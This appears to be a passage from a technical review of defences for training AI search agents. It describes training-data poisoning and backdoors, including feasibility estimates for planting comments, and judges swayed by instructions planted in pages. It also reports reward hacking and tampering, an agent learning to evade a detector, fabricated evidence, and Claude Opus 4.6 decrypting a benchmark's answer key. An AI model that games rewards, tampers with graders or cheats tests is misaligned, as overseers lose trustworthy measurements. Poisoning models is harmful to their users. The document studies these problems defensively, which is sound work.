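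| Parameters | Poisoning rate | Planted tokens | Shift towards the attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2,600,000 | 18.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5,200,000 | 18.7 points |

The 709-million-parameter model was trained at a tenth of the poisoning rate of the 65-million-parameter model in the row above, but it saw about the same amount of planted text, and the shift was similar. Product preferences are easy to shift, though, because little ordinary text compares the same two companies on the same point. A widely documented fact may be harder to change.

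Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. A given number of poisoned examples had about the same effect whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000, so trainers can't rely on a large fine-tuning set to dilute a few bad examples.

### How planted text reaches the training set

Before web text reaches a model, trainers extract it from the page and discard most of it as unsuitable. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would survive this process. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on real websites.

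1. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many trainers use, and found them on 3.4%.
2. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their copies of the pages. The standard extraction program kept 71.9% of these.
3. They applied the filters from an openly documented training set, Dolma 3, which check for junk text, language and quality. About 5.5% of the pages passed all of them.

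The overall chance for a randomly chosen page is the product of the three:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

This is only 0.13%, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

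The estimate probably makes the backdoor attack look easier than it is. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the attack depends on the amount of poisoned text, 250 comments would contain far too little. Many websites also have protections against automated posting that a saved copy of the page doesn't show, and other trainers may filter differently.

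The filters barely distinguished planted comments from natural ones. Pages with natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Some trainers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of the false or biased claims, presumably because a good rewrite preserves a passage's claims.

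A filter that looks for bad content can fail completely if the planted text doesn't contain the behaviour it produces. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made models learn secret responses to secret prompts, even though neither appeared in the training text. The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They suggest that dataset owners could use the method to detect unauthorized training.

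### Screening a poisoned model's answers

Trainers can also check a model's output without changing the model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard tests did not change.

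They screened for these responses using a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program breaks each response into links of this kind and flags the response if any link is missing from the graph. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and about four in five of the responses it flagged were harmful. That second figure would be lower in ordinary use, where harmful responses are rarer.

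The graph is a trusted reference, but here it blocks answers instead of training the model. It works because the poisoned text doesn't affect the graph. Like other trusted references, the graph can be incomplete or out of date, so a new treatment it doesn't yet contain would look like misinformation. Screening also leaves the false belief in the model, where it can affect any answer that bypasses the screen.

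### Learning from bad text without learning to write it

Deleting all suspect text would leave a model with little experience of what it will later have to recognize. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, bring the idea of the loss mask into pretraining. Their method, called SLUNG, labels each token as high-risk ($l_i = 1$) or low-risk ($l_i = 0$) and uses a different loss for each:

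$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \Big[\, l_i\, f(x_i) + (1-l_i)\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \Big]$$

Low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss. For high-risk tokens, Wang and colleagues tried two versions of $f$. The masked version sets $f$ to zero, so the model reads the tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The *unlikelihood* version sets $f$ to $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, which trains the model to avoid them. At $p = 0.2$, the unlikelihood loss is $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$, and it falls to zero as $p$ does.

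The model can still learn from high-risk text through the low-risk text that follows it. If a forum user repeats the Orison claim and another replies that the records point to Brindle, trainers can mask the claim and train on the reply. To predict the reply well, the model has to process the claim and learn how people respond to such claims.

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on toxic language. They continued pretraining OLMo 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit threads containing toxic comments. A classifier labelled the toxic sentences. Ordinary training on these threads made the model write much more toxic text. Both versions of SLUNG avoided most of this increase, but the resulting models' internal states still separated toxic from harmless comments better than those of the model trained ordinarily on all the text. The unlikelihood version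 was worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, perhaps because it pushes the model away from Reddit's general style as well as its toxic language.

In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on facts about fictitious authors and marked only the authors' names as high-risk.

| Training | Answers that contain an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
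| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often used names because it copied them from the questions. When the names were masked, the model rarely wrote them but still learned many of the facts about the people named.

That result suggests that masking part of a false claim may not keep a model from learning it. If trainers masked the words "Orison Fabrication" but not the rest of the sentence, the model could still learn that the company meets both conditions. They would have to find and mask the entire claim, along with any later sentence that takes it for granted. Finding it is hard because, although a classifier can often recognize an insult from its wording, it can't tell a false delivery time from a true one that way.

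Trainers could decide how to treat text by its source instead of judging each claim. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs separate readers' comments from the main text, so that trainers can remove the comments or filter them more strictly. Trainers could also keep the comments as context but mask the loss on them. They would not need to recognize the poison, but masking would also stop the model from learning to write the many accurate and useful comments.

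### Source labels and inoculation prompts

Another approach keeps all the text as a target but puts a label before each document to indicate its source or quality. Suppose 60 comments in the training set name Orison as the supplier that meets the two conditions, and 40 checked records name Brindle. Without labels, the model fits these passages best by giving Orison a probability of 60%. With labels, it can predict "Orison" after the label for comments and "Brindle" after the label for records. When people use the model, the trainers supply the label for records.

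Such a label does not necessarily make the model believe the records. The model may learn only that text after one label sounds formal and text after the other sounds casual. The label can also become a shortcut if every document that carries it gives the same answer, as in the fact-checking data, where every low-trust source was paired with "refutes". A test of belief would have to ask about the claim in a new form and without the label, because a model that gives the records' answer only after seeing their label has learned to imitate the source without trusting it.

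Wang and colleagues object that such labels still train the model to produce the unwanted text and only suppress it later. An attacker who can supply the label, or who can modify a copy of the model, may be able to make the model produce that text again. Labeling sources as reliable also gives attackers a reason to insert text into them. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in the copies that trainers download. That would be 0.27% of the text in their pretraining set, more than any poisoning rate they tested.

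*Inoculation prompting* replaces the label with an explanation in ordinary language. During training, the model sees a statement that the text it is about to train on is unreliable, or that the behaviour in it is undesirable. The statement is absent when people use the model. If the method works, the model associates what it learns with the stated circumstances instead of adopting it as its general behaviour.

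This might work partly because the warning makes the update smaller. The push on a target token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the model would normally give "Orison" a probability of 5%, but gives it 60% after a warning that an unreliable comment follows. Then $1-p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.40. The model still learns something from the token, but it does so with the warning in its context, and some of that learning may not carry over to prompts without a warning.

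*Inoculate Everything*, a proposal on the discussion forum LessWrong, would extend this to all of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each document would begin with a description of its source and likely quality, separated from the text by a special token. Only the model's operator could insert this token, so nobody could fake a description inside a web page. The proposal reports no experiments of its own, but it cites earlier findings that inoculation prompting partly limits the harm from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. It also describes an experiment by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, in which inoculation worked better when the trainers had high-confidence labels for the text.

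*Inoculate Everything* raises several objections to its own idea. If every document began with the same description, the model might memorize it and ignore its meaning. If bad text were very common in some setting, the model might reproduce it there regardless of the description. A model that changes its behaviour according to a description is also easier to misuse, because someone could describe a situation that calls for the bad behaviour. Finally, a model at the start of pretraining can't yet understand the description.

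### What grading against a trusted reference can undo later

Later training may undo some of the effect of poison that gets through. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on clean conversations and safety examples. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift towards the attacker's choice, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The 2.6-point shift that remained in the largest model could be due to chance, because the test used only 20 comparisons for each of three pairs of companies.

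These results are more encouraging than those of Zhang and colleagues, who still found biased beliefs in models of up to 7 billion parameters after two kinds of fine-tuning. The two experiments differ in their fine-tuning data and in the number of beliefs tested, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Both used good responses or preferences for fine-tuning, so neither tested training in which a verifier grades the model's own answers against a trusted reference.

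Such grading should work against a false belief if the training set includes a question about it and some rollouts still give the right answer. The more completely an attack succeeds, the fewer rollouts will do so. Grading may also stop a model from stating a falsehood but fail to teach it the truth. For example, Chen and colleagues' model avoided errors on short questions mainly by declining to answer.

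Most planted beliefs will not come up in the training questions, because a set of 10,000 questions can't cover every product, company and medical claim that someone might want to distort. Training on them could still protect the model on other subjects if it taught the model to check its memory against the documents it finds when answering, provided that those documents aren't false as well.

Backdoors are harder to correct this way. Trainers who suspect a particular false belief can add questions about it to their training set, but they can't add a trigger they don't know. If none of the training prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model behaves like a clean one in every rollout and earns the same rewards, so training never penalizes the backdoor. It may still fade as a side effect of other changes to the model. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, a backdoor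 that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether it would survive realistic fine-tuning.

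## Keeping the inputs from changing the grade

A loss mask keeps a retrieved page out of the training target, but the page can still influence the model through the reward. Suppose a judge reads the whole rollout before grading it, and the Orison review contains an instruction for automated graders to accept the answer. If the judge follows it, "Orison Fabrication" earns a full point even though the stored answer is "Brindle Components". This would violate Premise 3. This kind of error is worse than an accidental one of the same size because the page's author chooses which answers benefit.

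### When the reward depends on where the agent is

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn from a reward signal that can be wrong. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, an imagined household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

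In their model, the agent moves between states, and each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is the corruption function for that state. In most states it changes nothing, but in the shower it turns every value into 1. This error, like a wrong stored answer, doesn't average out.

If any corruption function is possible, no agent can learn the true rewards. For any world with true rewards $\dot R$, there is another with true rewards $1-\dot R$ and a corruption function that produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. Doing well in one therefore means doing badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, how much less true reward an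 agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. They show that even the best agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. A robot that leaves the shower to bake cakes can't rule out that the shower reward was true and the cake reward false.

Limiting the amount of corruption isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which at most two states are corrupt and high rewards are common. Even if the agent knows this and aims for the true reward instead of the observed one, it can settle permanently in a state with the lowest true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it would lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step.

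The trouble is that the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts a corrupt state's report. In *decoupled* reinforcement learning, the agent can also observe the rewards of other states. Suppose there are two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false reports:

| What the agent can observe | Report in state 1 | Report in state 2 | True rewards that fit |
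|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current state's reward | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rewards | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other pair of true rewards would mean that both states' reports were false. More generally, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states of which at most $q$ are corrupt, because the correct reports then outnumber the false ones.

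This result assumes that corruption depends on the agent's state when it makes the observation. For a search agent, the pages in view are part of that state. A judge that reads the Orison review along with the answer is therefore grading in the corrupt state, but a program that compares the answer with a stored name is not. Trainers could also take a majority vote among judges that each read different pages, but this would fail if most of them read copies of the review.

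### Grading an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the same idea to single actions. In their method, a supervisor scores an action by how much they approve of it, taking its long-term consequences into account. At each step:

1. The policy draws two actions independently, with the same probabilities.
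2. The agent carries out the first action, which may corrupt the grading.
3. The supervisor grades the second action, and the agent receives that grade with any corruption added.
4. Training changes the probability of the second action only.

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a grade of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next grade it receives. The agent currently chooses to work 80% of the time.

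| Action carried out | Action graded | Probability | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 0.64 | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0.16 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 0.16 | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0.04 | 10 |

Ordinary training grades the action the agent carried out, so working gets a grade of 1, tampering gets 10, and the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, working gets $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 11 = 3$ on average, and tampering gets $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2$. Tampering inflates both averages by 2, so working keeps its lead of 1. The average push towards working is this lead multiplied by $0.8 \times 0.2$, which is +0.16 with decoupling and $0.16 \times (1-10) = -1.44$ without it.

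Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without corruption, whatever the probabilities. The corruption depends only on the action carried out, so it raises the average grade of every graded action by the same amount. An equal bonus for every action doesn't change the average update. The corruption does make individual updates noisier, so the agent may need more of them.

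The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the supervisor grades. If tampering instead added 10 only to the grade for tampering, that grade would average $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, while working would still average 1, so training would favour tampering. Training would discourage tampering only if the agent tampered less than 10% of the time. A page that promotes one supplier is closer to this second case, because its author wants to raise the grade only for "Orison Fabrication".

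Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an avatar collects apples. The simulation stores each grade as the distance between two blocks, which the avatar can push or carry. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored grade differed from the true one by more than 10 at any point.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
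| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, stored out of the avatar's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that the remaining 6% were mostly accidental bumps. Most of the improvement came from approval, because an agent that maximizes approval one action at a time has no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so these agents had a better supervisor than most trainers could provide. The experiment didn't use a language model, and drawing a second action is harder when each action is a search lasting dozens of steps.

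### What the verifier reads

For language models, a simpler protection is to limit what the verifier reads. Each additional kind of text lets the verifier catch more faults but also gives outsiders another way to influence it.

| The verifier reads | What this can catch | Outside text that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Wrong answers | Whatever the model copies into its answer |
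| Answer and reasoning | Guesses and gaps in the argument | Passages the model quotes or paraphrases while reasoning |
| Answer and cited pages | Claims without support | Any page the model cites |
| Whole rollout | Careless searching and harmful actions | Every page the model retrieved |
| Counts from the tool log | Answers given without searching | None, if a program does the counting |

If the verifier can read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, training also favours reasoning that looks good to the verifier, even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. This makes the reasoning less useful to people who want to check the model's behaviour. OpenAI says its practice is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders.

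The method in the last row of the table avoids much of the trade-off. A program can check that a search took place without reading any of the results, so nothing written on a page can change the outcome of the check. But this check can't measure the quality of the search.

### Exact matching and judges

If a program checks for an exact match, the model can't gain reward by appending an argument for Orison to its answer, because the string no longer matches and the reward is 0. But the program also rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, and it can't give fair credit for a list with one item missing. Trainers use judges for such answers, but even a judge that sees only the question, the reference and the final answer reads text that the policy wrote, which may include something copied from a page. Even without an attacker, the policy can find wording that the judge overrates, since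 reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the reward. The rewards from Plesner and colleagues' weaker judge kept rising while the model's true score fell, as one would expect if the policy was finding such wording.

Chang and colleagues saw a mild case of this problem while training Rufus-Air to follow instructions. When they gave the judge about ten criteria per prompt, including some that were desirable but not necessary, the model wrote long, repetitive responses that covered as many as possible. They then kept only the necessary criteria and gave a positive reward only when a response met all of them. With this reward, responses became shorter during training.

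An alternative is to train a second model to catch manipulation. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering in the apple world. They subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability passed 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to move each block a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. An agent trained on ordinary reward tampered in 78%, so adding the detector did not reduce tampering.

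A judge that grades the starting model's answers accurately may still fail on answers from a policy that has spent thousands of steps learning what the judge accepts. Zhang and colleagues had people check their judge's 164 rubric decisions on 10 rollouts, and 95.1% were correct. But those rollouts came from a model before reinforcement learning, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the judge was by the end of training.

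Partial credit adds to the risk. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 persuades the judge to award it an extra 0.1, and the others all score 0. Chang and colleagues point out that GRPO then gives it an advantage of +3.75, the same as if it had been the only one to earn a full point. They therefore dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when training Rufus-Air to search. In a comparison where nothing else differed, scores on held-out questions over the course of training ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

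### Rufus-Air's rules for search

The search stage of Rufus-Air combines a judge with several rules that a program can check. The judge, Qwen3-32B, compares the final answer with the stored one and gives a score between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues then apply these rules:

- The judge sees a rollout only if the model commits to an explicit final answer.
- A positive reward requires at least two successful tool calls.
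- Malformed tool calls reduce the reward in proportion to their share of all calls, by up to half.
- A rollout that uses up its budget without answering gets −0.1.

An earlier version also gave a small bonus for putting an answer in a box, right or wrong. Chang and colleagues removed it after the policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without using any tools. The arithmetic of GRPO shows how a small bonus could have this effect. Suppose that none of eight rollouts finds the right answer, but four make a quick guess in a box and four are still searching when the budget runs out. Their rewards then differ only by the bonus, so after the usual division by the standard deviation, the guesses get an advantage of +1 and the unfinished searches get −1, however small the bonus is.

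Under the remaining rules, guessing still scores slightly better in such a group than leaving a search unfinished, since a wrong answer gets 0 and an unfinished search gets −0.1. Because Rufus-Air doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would be only +0.05 and −0.05. The tool-call rule checks that two calls succeeded but not that the answer depends on their results, so a model could remember the answer, make two pointless searches and get the full reward. Chang and colleagues look for this by inspecting rollouts instead of adding another rule.

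The finished search agent was evaluated with a different search engine and a stronger judge than in training. Its scores on three search benchmarks rose by 3.0 to 5.4 points during this training stage. A model that had only learned to exploit the training judge would probably not have improved under a different judge.

### Checking cited pages in CaRR

None of these rules stops a model from reaching the right answer after checking only some of a question's conditions. The verifier can catch this only by examining the evidence, which brings retrieved text back into the grading.

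The rubric that Zhang and colleagues combine with a checked answer does this. They call it CaRR, for citation-aware rubric rewards. Each statement in the rubric has blanks for the names that the agent has to find, and the judge grades a rollout in three steps:

1. It reads the final response and notes which name the agent gave for each blank. A statement with an unfilled blank fails.
2. A program collects the text that the agent saw from the pages it cited, up to 20 of them. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each completed statement.
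3. A program links statements that share a name, starting from the final answer. A supported statement counts only if a chain of other supported statements connects it to the answer.

The limit of 20 pages stops the agent from citing everything it has seen. The third step stops it from finding some company that fits one statement but has nothing to do with the answer. The method also adds the rubric score only to rollouts with a right answer. Zhang and colleagues removed some of these safeguards one at a time with their 4-billion-parameter model:

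| Version | BrowseComp | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 14.7 | 41.1 |
| Full method | 17.5 | 50.2 |
| Without the check for named entities | 16.5 | 46.6 |
| Without the check for connections | 15.1 | 44.0 |
| Rubric score added to wrong answers too | 13.3 | 40.8 |

Without the check for connections, the agent learned to satisfy statements with unrelated names. Rewarding wrong answers for good documentation did more harm, and the model ended up performing worse than the one trained on outcomes alone. Early in training, when few rollouts succeed, well-documented wrong answers can score above the group average, so training reinforces them.

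The full method also changed how the agent worked. Agents trained on outcomes alone made fewer and fewer tool calls and tended to answer after checking only the last few conditions. With the rubric reward, the number of calls fell at first and then kept rising. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all three 30-billion-parameter agents had solved, the average question had 10.1 statements. The agent supported and connected 4.5 of them before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on outcomes alone, and 5.2 with the rubric reward, which is still only about half.

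None of these safeguards addresses a cited page that contains text written to influence the judge. Because wrong answers get zero reward, such a page could affect at most 0.3 of the reward, and only when the answer was already right. This is a strong limit when a group contains both right and wrong answers, but when all eight rollouts are right, their rewards differ only because of the rubric score. If four cite the hostile page and get a reward of 1, while four cite ordinary pages that support half as many statements and get 0.85, the advantages are +1 and −1. The model would learn to prefer the hostile page as a source. The judge also decides whether the final answer is right, so the limit holds only if trainers keep page text out of that decision.

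### Checking the declared source in SOAR

In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) deal with a related fault they call evidence fabrication, in which a model's reasoning doesn't rest on what it retrieved. In one of their examples, an agent trained with Search-R1 is asked where France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase. None of the retrieved passages names the place, but the agent writes that, according to the search results, it was Paris. The answer is right and earns full reward, which reinforces the habit of inventing support.

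SOAR makes the model keep its sources apart. With each search query, the program also asks the model what it already knows, showing it only the query and not its earlier reasoning. The results appear side by side, one set marked internal and the other external. Before it answers, the model has to declare which of the two it is relying on. The reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{source}}$$

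The last term rewards an answer that matches the source the model declared. A program checks this by exact matching, so no judge reads the retrieved pages during training.

Huang and colleagues also trained a version in which Claude Opus 4.8 did the source check. Averaged over seven question sets and four runs, its accuracy was 0.4187, compared with 0.4160 for exact matching. The judge version did better on some sets and worse on others, so exact matching lost almost no accuracy on short factual answers. The paper's significance test against Search-R1 repeats the judge version's figures exactly, so it probably doesn't describe the exact-match version. Exact matching would be less useful for answers that may not appear in any source, such as a calculated result or a plain "yes".

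A separate judge then measured how often each 3-billion-parameter model fabricated evidence:

| Method | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 7.57% | 24.14% |
| Separate sources, no source reward | 6.75% | 2.75% | 10.79% |
| SOAR | 4.05% | 1.34% | 6.92% |

People agreed with this judge in 197 of 200 cases, but the comparison with Search-R1 is still not quite even. The judge checks whether the reasoning depends on facts in the information shown to the model, which in SOAR includes the model's own recollections. An answer from memory can therefore count as grounded in SOAR but as fabricated in Search-R1. The drop from 6.75% to 4.05% doesn't have this problem, so it better measures the source reward's effect. On four sets of multi-step questions, the reward also raised average accuracy from 0.319 to 0.333.

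Wrong answers can also earn the source reward. Suppose that none of eight rollouts finds Brindle Components. Five answer "Orison Fabrication" and correctly declare that it came from an external source, while three give a name that appears in neither source. If all eight follow the required format, the first five score 0.3 and the others 0.2. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of about +0.77 and −1.29, so the model learns to copy the false review. The page changes the grade by containing the wrong name, without persuading a judge. Giving the source reward only to right answers, as CaRR does with its rubric score, would remove this effect.

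Huang and colleagues also tested how false pages affect training. In 5% of the training samples, they replaced correct evidence with misleading text, choosing obscure questions that the model could already answer from memory. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model's accuracy fell from 0.415 to 0.376, and SOAR's fell from 0.448 to 0.429. In the fabrication test, Search-R1's rate rose from 16.08% to 18.23% and SOAR's from 4.05% to 4.38%. They attribute this to the samples rewarding a model for ignoring what it retrieves, which the ordinary search agents learned to do even when the pages were good. A correct reference and an accurate verifier did not prevent this, because relying on memory was the easiest way to earn the reward on those questions.

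## Keeping the reference out of the model's reach

A model can earn the reward without weighing any evidence if it remembers the answer, and a search agent can also do so by finding the stored answer online. Suppose the trainers publish the supplier question on a public website, along with the answer "Brindle Components". A rollout that opens this page scores 1, regardless of how it would have treated the Orison review. Premise 4 requires trainers to prevent this. They have to hide any page that pairs the question with its answer, but leave the records that point to Brindle available, because without them the model would have no honest way to solve the question.

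### Leaks in medical question sets

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often agents run into such pages on the live web. They used six sets of medical questions and looked for three levels of leak:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage* means that the search results include an address connected with a question set. A program compared each address with a list of patterns, which covered the names of the sets, exam-preparation sites, and data-hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub.
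- *Question-context leakage* means that the agent opens a page with the question's wording or source passage but not its answer. A program found the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, then divided its length by the question's.
- *Explicit answer leakage* means that the page contains both the question and its answer. A language model judged whether the page gave direct evidence for the stored answer. On one set, it found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, 94.85% of the leaks it reported were real.

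The main experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent. Only finding explicit answers consistently raised its accuracy. When a suspicious web address appeared in the results, the agent was more accurate than on other questions in four question sets and less accurate in two. Finding question context had mixed effects. On MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, accuracy was 61.7% on the 115 questions where the agent found the context but no answer, compared with 87.3% overall. This may be because an agent searches for a question's exact wording when it is already stuck.

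For explicit answers, the counts that Wang and colleagues report give these figures:

| Question set | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Effect on the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 94.9% | 84.7% | +2.5 points |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% | 97.6% | 94.4% | +0.2 |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 88.9% | 75.8% | +0.4 |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 97.1% | 91.1% | +0.2 |
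| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 2.0% | 100% | 23.3% | +1.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 73.9% | 40.3% | +0.3 |

The last column assumes that the leaked questions were as hard as the others, which may not be true. Wang and colleagues give a higher figure, up to 4%. It seems to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions without a suspicious address. Only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so copied answers can explain at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may exist only because the two groups of questions differed in difficulty.

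Some commercial agents found leaks more often. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer. Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaks for those questions, but it found them for 78% of the questions in PubMedQA, a set written from PubMed articles. A curated collection therefore protects only questions that come from outside it.

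### What a leak teaches during training

A leak that raises a test score by a point or two is a small problem, but a leak in training can do more damage because GRPO compares rollouts on the same question. But Gemini scored 97% on those MedQA questions even with search turned off. On questions this easy, nearly every rollout succeeds anyway, so the leak has little effect on the update.

When the model can't answer a question honestly, it succeeds only in rollouts where it finds the leak. If this happens in one rollout out of a group of eight, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. Training then makes everything the model did in that rollout more likely, including searching for the question's exact wording or the name of the question set. Leaks therefore affect training most on the hardest questions, which trainers need to keep improving a strong model.

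Wang and colleagues' agent already used leaks in this way, though they were only testing it. On MedQA, its provisional answer was right 7.7% of the time at the turn when it found a leaked answer and 89.7% of the time at the next turn. The first figure understates its ability, because they counted a missing answer as wrong. In one case, the agent abandoned its own reasoning and adopted the answer it had found on Chegg, a homework-help site.

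### Claude Opus 4.6 and the encrypted answers

Encrypting the answers doesn't always keep them out of a model's reach. BrowseComp, a set of more than 1,200 questions that require persistent searching, has an encrypted answer key. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, Anthropic's model recognized that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the key.

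Anthropic later improved its method for detecting unintended solutions and corrected the scores in the system card for Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model and its tests. Anthropic made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model:

| Model and setting | Newly detected unintended solutions | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
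| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |

These counts cover every kind of unintended solution, so decryption may account for only a few of them. In each setting, they make up less than 1% of the questions. For the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked the answers wrong. For the other runs, it blocked the leaks and ran the questions again. Opus then got 8 of its 11 right and Sonnet got 5 of 11. Opus could probably have solved most of its 11 without the leaks, unless it found copies that the new blocklist also missed.

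### Where to train a search agent

Trainers can reduce leaks by choosing what the agent can search. On the live web, an agent finds the same mix of good and bad pages that it will see in use, but it may also find copies of the training questions. The same query may return different pages a week later, which makes a failed rollout hard to reproduce. If the agent can post or buy things, its mistakes affect real people.

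A frozen corpus, such as the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Jin and colleagues used, avoids most of these problems. The same query always returns the same pages, nobody outside is affected, and trainers can search the collection for leaks in advance. But Wikipedia contains few deliberate lies, and the model has probably read most of it in pretraining, so on familiar material it can get much of the reward by answering from memory. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 89.0% on MedQA with search turned off and 91.3% with it on. Trainers can first ask each question without search and drop those the model answers correctly.

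A simulated search engine is a language model that writes the search results. *ZeroSearch*, for example, uses one to write both useful and useless pages, increasing the share of useless ones as training goes on. Trainers can easily ask for any mixture of true and false pages. However, the simulator needs the right answer to write a useful page about an obscure supplier. If the trainers provide it, they put the reference into the search results. The policy may then learn to recognize how the simulator writes when given the answer, a skill that would be useless on real pages.

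The fourth option is a sealed web, which consists of saved or invented websites on a network with no connection to the outside.

| Place | Realism | Leakage | Repeatability | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | Highest | High for published questions | Low | Possible if the agent can post, buy or log in |
| Frozen corpus | Low if it holds one kind of page | Low, apart from what the model remembers | High | None |
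| Simulated search engine | Limited by the simulator's writing | High if the simulator knows the answer | High if trainers save its pages | None |
| Sealed web | High if the sites are convincing | Low if trainers check the saved pages | High | None while the seal holds |

### Google's mirror dimension

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a sealed web for testing auto browse, a feature that lets an agent operate the Chrome browser. Google wanted to run thousands of tests without affecting real websites, and to start every test from the same conditions. The system works as follows:

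1. A person describes what users might do on a site, such as buying something with a coupon. One AI agent turns the description into a specification and another writes the site. Others then try out the pages and report faults until the site works.
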